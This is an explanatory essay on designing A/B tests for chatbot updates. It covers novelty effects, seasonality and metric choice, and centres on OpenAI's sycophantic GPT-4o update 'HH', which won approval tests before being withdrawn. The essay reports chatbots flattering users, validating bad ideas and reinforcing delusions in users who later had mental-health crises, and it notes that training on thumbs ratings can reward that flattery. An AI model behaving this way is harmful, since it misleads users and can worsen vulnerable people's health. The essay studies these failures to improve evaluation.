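This gave no results until the end, so the researchers added another group that received the changed ads but consisted of newly drawn cookies each day. Until then, these cookies had received the normal ads almost all the time, and the team could compare them every day with cookies that had received the changed ads for weeks. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

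Cookies that survive for three months may belong to unusual users, but the researchers argued that a flaw in the cookies would not explain why the learned effect followed the quality of the ads. They also noted that larger changes in the ads produced larger effects. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

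Researchers at Microsoft and Google disagree about how useful the more elaborate design is. Sadeghi and colleagues think seasonal changes in an effect are rarely large enough to seriously bias their two-arm estimator. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a model. Both groups may be right about their own products. At Google, the learned effects were often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the ads, so even a slight seasonal change in the immediate effect could hide them. An AI company that often edits its system prompts or serving software is probably in a situation closer to Google's.

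According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, Facebook stopped sending some users its less relevant notifications. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. The summary gives no figures and doesn't say when they overtook the control group. A plausible reason is that people slowly learned that the remaining notifications were worth opening. A two-week test would have made the change look like a mistake.

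### What month-long chatbot studies found

Researchers have now run several weeks-long randomised studies of chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They had adjusted the model's internal activations so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", with jokes, simulated emotion and stories about itself. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

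After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so fading novelty and fading primacy seem to have narrowed the gap about equally. At those rates, the lead would have vanished after about 11 more conversations, but the trends may well have levelled off first.

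Attachment, unlike liking, grew over the month. Participants in every group became sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had used the relationship-seeking versions also wanted future AI companionship more, by 5.8 points, but their emotional and social health was no better. A test that stopped after the first few conversations would have measured liking near its peak and missed most of the other findings.

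People who say they want companionship may not use a chatbot much. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use a chatbot or play word games, then followed up four weeks after the study. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 14 had kept using the chatbot and 40 had kept playing the games.

Early liking doesn't always fade. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week study of 1,364 US adults, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. From the start, participants with a sycophantic AI felt more understood than those with a neutral one, and the gap widened. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and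 the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. Even so, a longer test that tracked only liking would have kept favouring the sycophantic version.

Preferences can also shift in a lasting way. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Participants assigned to personal topics came to prefer AI more, and people less, for discussing personal issues. Non-personal topics didn't have this effect. An update that steers conversations towards personal matters could therefore change what users want from later models.

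Benefits can also take time to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Resilience rose over time among people who had the app but stayed steady in the control group. A test of a few days would probably have missed the improvement.

### When the effect depends on the season

Random assignment keeps seasonal effects from biasing comparisons between arms, but it doesn't remove them from changes that all arms share. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different conversation topics for four weeks. This appears to be the same experiment that Shi and colleagues analysed. Across the groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot,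 the researchers warned that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The experiment allowed a fair comparison of voice with text, but its evidence on the effects of chatbot use in general came from a before-and-after comparison.

Season can also change the effect itself. Suppose an update raises approval by four points on homework questions and lowers it by one point on everything else. In July, homework makes up 10% of the questions, and in October it makes up 40%:

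July effect = 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5 points

October effect = 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = +1.0 points.

An A/B test in July would correctly find that the update lowers approval in July, and a company that rejected it for that reason would miss a one-point gain in approval in October. If the team records the type of question, it can measure the effect on each type in July and reweight the results to October's mix. This assumes that the update helps with a summer-school question as much as with a term-time one. Repeating the test in October would check that assumption.

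A test that ran from July into October would show the effect rising by 1.5 points. With the two-arm estimator, this rise would look like users coming to like the update more, although none of them had changed how they responded to it. Early- and late-exposed groups would show no difference in October, because both would be asking the same mix of questions.

### What a long test costs

While a test runs, one group of users gets the worse version, and engineers have to maintain both. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less so during a long test because an update can drive away the users who like it least.

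Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. Ad clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, then settled back to almost no change (+0.02). But users left sooner, so the expected total clicks over each user's remaining time with the service fell by 0.70. A team can count users who have left as zero for clicks or messages but not for ratings, so a team that tracks approval should also report how many users in each arm are still active.

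The arms also mix more over time, because people clear their cookies, buy new phones or open second accounts. By the earlier formula for mixed arms, if 2% of each arm's use involves the wrong version in the first week, the test shows 96% of the true effect. If that share reaches 15% by the twelfth week, the test shows 70%. A constant effect would then seem to fade, much like a novelty effect. Assigning versions by signed-in account instead of by cookie slows the mixing, and restricting the analysis to users present from the start also helps.

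For AI companies, the hardest limit on test length may be how soon they replace their models. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so a three-month test of GPT-5.4 would have ended well after its successor appeared. The company can keep the test going by moving the new arm to each new model, but it then measures the effect of a sequence of models. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and ask whether short tests of each change could help separate the long-term effects of those changes. A long test is easier to justify for a trait that carries over from one model to the next, such as how warm the chatbot is, because the result will still be useful after the company replaces the tested model.

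## Choosing what to measure when approval can mislead

Even a large, long and properly randomised A/B test can favour the worse version if the company measures the wrong things. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because it was too sycophantic.

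### How HH won its test

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By that April, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests that followed, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

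For the update, OpenAI also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI later wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

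OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings as a measure in its A/B tests. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model flatter more, and an A/B test that relies on the same kind of feedback counts the extra flattery as an improvement instead of revealing the problem.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to choose between good figures and the testers' impressions,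 and it chose the figures.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began the rollback on Monday 28 April.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, as the default. But Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries take this to include GG. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. That spring and summer, some users had mental-health crises while talking with ChatGPT.

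### Why a bigger test would not have helped

Because the test was randomised, a change in season or in the user base can't explain HH's lead. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the lead or the length of the test, so chance or novelty may have contributed. A much larger test could show with more precision that HH made people more likely to approve and return, but it couldn't show that HH was better for them.

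Testing several candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose a company compares five versions whose approval ratings differ for two unrelated reasons. Differences in usefulness have a standard deviation of 1 point, and differences in flattery have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard deviation of approval is then √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 points, and the best of five versions will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

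winner's lead = 1.16 × 2.24 = 2.6 points.

Flattery accounts for four-fifths of the variance in approval, so on average it also accounts for four-fifths of the winner's lead, or 2.1 points. Usefulness accounts for the other 0.5 points. With 20 candidates, flattery would add 3.3 points to the winner's lead. Unlike the winner's curse, this bias doesn't shrink with more users or disappear when the company repeats the test, because people really do approve of the winner more.

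The choice of control arm also matters. If it used GG, as seems likely, HH only had to outperform a version that was itself too sycophantic. Suppose an older model flattered users in 4% of answers, GG in 7% and HH in 9%. Comparing HH with GG would show a rise of two points, although the rise since the older model was five.

### What people approve of and what helps them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured approval alongside one possible harm in two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had posted to an online forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's answer that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o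 for eight rounds.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. But they were 28% less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising, in the imagined disputes and 10% less willing in the real ones. People who used the sycophantic AI also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who used the non-sycophantic one, so asking users whether a model is biased probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

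The live experiment probably exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy because Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been avoiding condemnation as much as seeking flattery. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some people who didn't apologize may not have owed an apology.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they used a neutral AI for comparison. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored higher for emotional support, recognition of the person's strengths and a sense of certainty, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up combines all of these in one rating. A company that asked separately about practical advice would have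 seen little or no gain from the sycophantic version.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled AIs and chose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI over a neutral one and one that challenged the user. People who picked the sycophantic AI more often described it as the most understanding of the three and the easiest to talk with. Those who picked the challenging AI more often credited it with the most objective advice.

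A company can also lose approval by making its model less sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make one "objective" and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with the model's ordinary behaviour. They first ran all four versions through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions.

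| Version | Correct after pressure | Supported both sides of the same conflict | Satisfaction compared with objective version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.52 |

The objective version gave the most reliable answers under pressure, but people found it less satisfying and less respectful than the others. The two sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, although with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails using the AI's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

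Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so they can't say whether people would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Their prompts may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree. If people disliked the tone, a company could fix that without giving up accuracy.

If extra sycophancy adds little approval to an already agreeable model, as the results suggest, some of HH's lead over GG may have come from its other improvements. The larger risk may be when a company tries to correct a sycophantic model and its A/B test shows a loss. OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-5, which validated users less than GPT-4o and struck some of them as cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

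*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of AI refusals, found that satisfaction can also differ from users' own judgement of accuracy. Explaining a refusal made people considerably more satisfied with it when refusals were infrequent, but had no significant benefit when they were frequent. An update that makes a model say more often that it can't answer might therefore lose approval even if users make fewer mistakes as a result.

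### Ratings of real conversations

The experiments used recruited participants, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The study used a grading model to identify conversations that could lead users to believe something false, to let the AI make moral judgements for them, or to hand over important personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

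The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users in the latter conversations often expressed regret. Ratings may therefore reflect a harm only after the user has noticed it. A user may give a draft a thumbs-up, send it, and regret it the next day.

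This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different answers. But the pattern held in every subject area, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers of these kinds, had Claude answer each prompt 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes. Picking from larger samples did not reduce the rate of harmful answers or raise it much. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, didn't filter out harmful answers,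 but it also didn't favour them as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest.

### Bing's bug and a better measure

Companies had this problem with usage figures long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results.

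Bing's leaders wanted a larger share of all searches, so the result looked like progress. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each arm, so that number can't show whether the new version is better. Queries per session should usually fall, since people who find an answer quickly need fewer searches. But they can also fall because people give up, so a drop is good only if users still complete their tasks. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise because satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments.

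Suppose users in the control arm average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, or 20 queries in total. Users shown worse results average 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries per session, or about 22 queries. Total queries rise by 10% because each task takes more work, while sessions per user fall by 2%.

Amazon made a similar mistake with pop-up advertisements. Greg Linden (2012) recalled on his blog that the ads won A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customer happiness and the company's revenue in the long term.

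### Do return visits show usefulness?

Bing's better measure, sessions per user, reflects return visits. HH did well on those, so the measure might have favoured HH too. OpenAI still defends tracking return visits. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

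Return visits have some advantages over ratings as a measure. Coming back takes more effort than pressing a button, and people have other chatbots to choose from. Return visits can also be counted for everyone in the test, while ratings come only from people who choose to leave them. A company that counts visits rather than minutes has less reason to drag out a conversation.

But the argument works better for search than for chatbots. People usually come to a search engine with a question that arose elsewhere, so they return if it answered the last one well. A chatbot can also give people reasons to return that are unrelated to any task, such as praise or company. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the model that made them less willing to repair a conflict. Failure can also bring people back, since someone given a faulty fix for their program needs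 ChatGPT again that day, while someone given a working one may not.

Return visits are easier to interpret when they are broken down by what people come back for. If an update brings people back for coding, homework and personal conversations, the model has probably become more useful. If nearly all the extra visits are for personal conversations, the company should check the model's answers in those conversations for flattery. It can also ask a random sample of users a day later whether the advice worked.

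Measuring satisfaction over a longer period isn't enough by itself. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with the kind in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, which kept its appeal throughout.

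### The GPT-5 router and daily use

A fall in daily use can be just as hard to interpret. The GPT-5 router, which OpenAI removed for Free and Go users in December 2025, had reportedly reduced daily use even though it sent more questions to stronger models.

Little is known about how OpenAI measured this effect. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays it from WIRED, gives neither the size of the fall nor the design of any test. Comparing daily use before and after the router's launch would have mixed the router's effect with GPT-5's, because OpenAI released both at the same time. An A/B test that turned the router off for a random group would have separated the two.

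OpenAI gave other reasons for the change. It told WIRED that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in its release note that the purpose was "to maximize choice", since users could still select the reasoning model themselves. Cost may have mattered too, because reasoning models are expensive to run. The router had raised Plus subscribers' use of these models from 7% to 24%, but OpenAI kept it for those paying customers.

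Even if the fall in daily use was real, it doesn't show that users were wrong to dislike the router. Suppose the fast model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and the reasoning model answers 85% correctly but takes several minutes. If 20% of users leave before the slow answer arrives, the share who get a correct answer is

0.8 × 85% = 68%.

The stronger model would then help slightly fewer people. If only 5% left, it would help about 81%. The number of daily active users can't show which of these happened, but an A/B test could, by recording how many people in each arm received a correct answer before leaving.

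Removing the router also ended the rerouting of sensitive conversations for Free and Go users. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default for these users, scored better on safety tests. A company can't tell from daily use whether a model is safer, so it needs to measure safety separately and stop the change if the results are poor.

### One criterion, with guardrails

The overall evaluation criterion is the measure experimenters use to decide whether to release a change. It can combine several measures, but the company should agree on the weights before the test so that nobody can choose a favourable measure afterwards. Kohavi and colleagues recommend starting from a customer's value over the whole time they use the product. They also warn against a criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong.

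A single measure is rarely enough. Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out in *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on experiments, that using revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its website with ads. Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of the user's experience.

For a chatbot, a team might give task completion twice the weight of the return rate. Suppose it tests two candidates against the current version:

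| Change, in percentage points | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Tasks completed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Users who return | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sycophantic answers | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Criterion: 2 × tasks + return | 0.0 | +2.2 |

Approval alone would favour A, but the criterion favours B. A could still win with different weights. If the return rate counted three times as much as task completion, A would score 2.5 and B 1.6. A guardrail measure prevents this because it can block a release however well the candidate does on the main criterion. If the company allows sycophantic answers to rise by at most half a point, A fails under any weights.

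An update should pass a guardrail only if the whole margin of error stays within the guardrail's limit, as in a test of whether a cheaper model is no worse. But the more guardrails there are, the more likely this rule is to block a harmless update. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The company should therefore reserve guardrails for harms that would make it cancel a release, and make the test large enough to measure those harms well.

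Guardrails that compare each update only with the current version can also let a model get slowly worse. If every update is allowed to add half a point of sycophancy, five updates can add 2.5 points without any of them failing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year by the time it withdrew HH. A fixed upper limit, or a comparison with a version from a year earlier, would catch this drift. Either would also have been a better standard for HH than GG was.

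A grading model can make this kind of guardrail much cheaper to measure than approval. If 5% of the current version's answers are sycophantic, the earlier sample-size formula gives the number needed to detect a one-point change:

n = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 users per arm, with one graded answer each.

The earlier approval example needed 1.28 million users per arm because only 2% of them left a rating, and ratings can be even rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for software developers in which users rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers instead judged satisfaction from the tone of the developer's next message, which they could do in about two-thirds of conversations. That gives a company far more data, but it still measures how people felt about an answer rather than whether it helped.

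A company can check its proposed criterion and guardrails together by applying them to past experiments whose outcomes it now understands, especially failures. If HH would still have passed OpenAI's new rules, those rules need more work.

### Testing for sycophancy directly

A targeted test checks the model's answers for flattery, so it can detect flattery that users don't notice or don't mind. Anthropic developed one in 2022, and OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process after the rollback. Most such tests change something about the user that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the tester asks for feedback on a poem, then asks again after adding "I really like this poem". If the praise increases, the model is responding to the user's opinion rather than to the poem.

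Naveed and Fain's tests take several other approaches. One describes the same conflict from each person's point of view and counts how often the model tells both people they are not at fault. Another asks the model a factual question, then challenges its correct answer to see whether it backs down. ELEPHANT, a set of personal questions and posts, measures whether the model validates the user, avoids direct disagreement and accepts the user's framing of the situation.

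One score isn't enough, because sycophantic behaviours don't always rise together. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often on ELEPHANT, in 94% of answers. But the strongly sycophantic one was much more likely to support both sides of a conflict and to give up a correct answer under pressure. In the feedback test, the ordinary version was already as sycophantic as those two. When its feedback changed after users said they liked a piece of work, it became more positive 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the objective version.

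The tests also need to resemble real use. OpenAI found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and a test that starts every conversation without those memories would miss this effect. A company could run both versions on longer conversations with saved memories, including some in which the user is plainly wrong.

### Giving experts the power to block a release

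Targeted tests cover only the problems someone has thought to test for. Expert testers can notice others, as they did with HH, but this helps only if their judgement can affect the decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI later promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, including when the evidence is qualitative, as the testers' was.

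Experts can be wrong too. They aren't typical users, and they may object to a new style just because they are used to the old one. They were right in the memorable case of HH, but OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers disliked an update that later turned out well, so nobody can say how much weight a vague objection deserves.

An objection is more useful when the team turns it into a testable claim. "HH feels off" could become "HH praises bad ideas more often than GG does". The team could then give both versions 500 poor business plans and have people who don't know which model wrote which answer count the unwarranted praise. If GG praised 20% of the plans and HH 30%, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of error of about 5, enough to confirm the testers' suspicion. The test would take days rather than weeks, and the release could wait for the results.

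## Harms that arrive late or reach few users

A team can measure how often a model gives unwarranted praise within days, because it can generate as many answers as it needs. Harm to users is harder to measure because it may affect so few people that an A/B test contains almost no cases, or it may appear only after the test has ended. Adding users helps a test detect rare harm, but a test with enough users can still be too short to detect late harm.

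### How many users a rare harm requires

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is uncertain, but it gives a realistic starting rate. Call the old version's rate p, and suppose the update raises it by a share r, so that r = 1 means doubling. If σ² is the average of the two arms' variances, the earlier sample-size formula becomes approximately

n = 8(2 + r) / (r²p) users per arm.

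| Rise in the rate | Users per arm | Expected cases, old and new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 34,000 | 24 and 48 |
| 50% | 114,000 | 80 and 120 |
| 10% | 2.4 million | 1,680 and 1,848 |

The 10% rise takes so many users to detect because it adds only a few cases to the many that would have occurred anyway. It would still matter, since 0.07% of ChatGPT's users is 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and a 10% rise would add 56,000 people a week. A company with 800 million weekly users can run a test large enough to detect that, but most companies can't. More serious outcomes are also rarer. If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000, detecting even a doubling takes 2.4 million users per arm.

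A harm can exist even when a test finds no cases of it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications that the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of patients. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3.

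By this "rule of three", if 10,000 people try a new model and none has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among 800 million users, that would be 240,000 people. The rule holds only if the testers resemble the eventual users and the team would notice every case.

Averages can hide harm concentrated in a small group. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group often had emotionally expressive conversations. If an update made 1 user in 200 lonelier by a full point on a four-point scale, average loneliness would rise by only 0.005 points.

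The team can analyse a group such as heavy users separately, but it should choose the members based on how they behaved before the test. Otherwise, if the update turns more people into heavy users, the heavy users in the two arms will not be comparable.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The sample sizes above assume a grading model that finds every case and flags nobody else. Real graders have a sensitivity, the share of true cases they find, and a specificity, the share of unaffected users they correctly leave unflagged. The rate they measure is

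measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

If the grader finds only half of the cases, detecting a doubling takes about 69,000 users per arm instead of 34,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 unaffected users, the doubling raises the measured rate by only about 26%, from 0.135% to 0.170%, and detecting it takes about 200,000 users per arm.

When a harm reaches few users, false alarms cause more error than missed cases because there are many more unaffected users to misclassify. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* likewise found that specificity (avoiding false alarms) mattered more than sensitivity (catching real cases) in estimates of how often new cases of a disease occur.

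Measurement errors matter much less when the outcome is common. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 patients in which software searches medical notes for a type of discussion that about a third of patients have. With perfect measurement, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%, it could still detect a difference of less than 10 points. A grader with 80% specificity would be useless for measuring a harm with a rate of 0.07%, because it would wrongly flag about a fifth of all users.

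A team can remove many false alarms by having clinicians review the flagged conversations without knowing which version each user had. With 69,000 users per arm, the grader in the example would flag about 210 people in total. If the clinicians recognised every false alarm, the test would no longer need 200,000 users per arm. In practice they would disagree about some cases, and the users may not want anyone to read their conversations.

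A more serious problem arises if the grader catches a larger share of cases in one version's conversations. If it catches 50% of the cases in the control arm and 70% in the update arm, the update appears to raise the rate by 40% even if it has no effect, and a larger test wouldn't correct the error.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial can establish

In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

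The clearest randomised finding is that people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Because people were assigned a version at random, the voices very probably caused the extra use.

The findings on wellbeing are harder to interpret. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The differences were at most 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale for loneliness and 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale for dependence.

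But the researchers had adjusted these comparisons for the time each person spent with ChatGPT, and the voices had increased that time. If extra time makes people lonelier, the adjustment removes that part of the voices' effect. Comparing the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, would include it.

In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But this is a correlation, and participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to find out whether heavy use causes harm.

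The trial also says little about crises. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would contain 0.7 cases on average.

Another experiment shows that some effects appear only after repeated conversations. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with an AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Among a separate group who had only one conversation, there was no such difference a month later.

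The people who discussed politics seem to have improved while the others stayed the same, so the gap may be a missed benefit rather than direct harm. Kirk and colleagues also estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial of 183 people that compared 21 days with a companion chatbot to word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but it was too small to detect harm to 1 user in 1,000.

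### Why reports of crises can't identify the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such reports can show what a model did. For example, ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. Medical reports add clinical detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered his illness, but the chatbot may have made it worse.

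These cases make it plausible that chatbots can contribute to a crisis. But the newspaper's count provides none of the figures researchers would need to show that a particular update made crises more common: how many of the update's users had a crisis, how many users it had, and the crisis rate those users would have had with the old version.

The number of known cases also depends on publicity, because families who read about one case may recognise another. Nearly 50 cases are known, compared with the 560,000 people a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the known count could double without any change in the underlying rate.

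The timing doesn't show which version caused a harm either. HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was available to everyone for only a few days. GG, the version before it, was in use before and after those days. A conversation that lasted for weeks could have included answers from both.

OpenAI could learn more from its own records by running an earlier version of the model on the conversations that led to crises. This would show whether the earlier version would have challenged a delusion that the later one encouraged, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway.

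In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at one US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis.

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so an even spread would have put only about 16 cases there. The excess is unlikely to be chance, but the release wasn't the only change between the two periods. In the later months, more people were using chatbots, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

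The findings are more useful for deciding whom to study. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered symptoms in 3 who had been healthy.

The hospital study's rate, 0.013% of patients, is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures, although the researchers note that the two are broadly in line. OpenAI counted signs in one week's messages, while the hospital study counted problems that clinicians had written down over more than three years.

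### Keeping a comparison group after release

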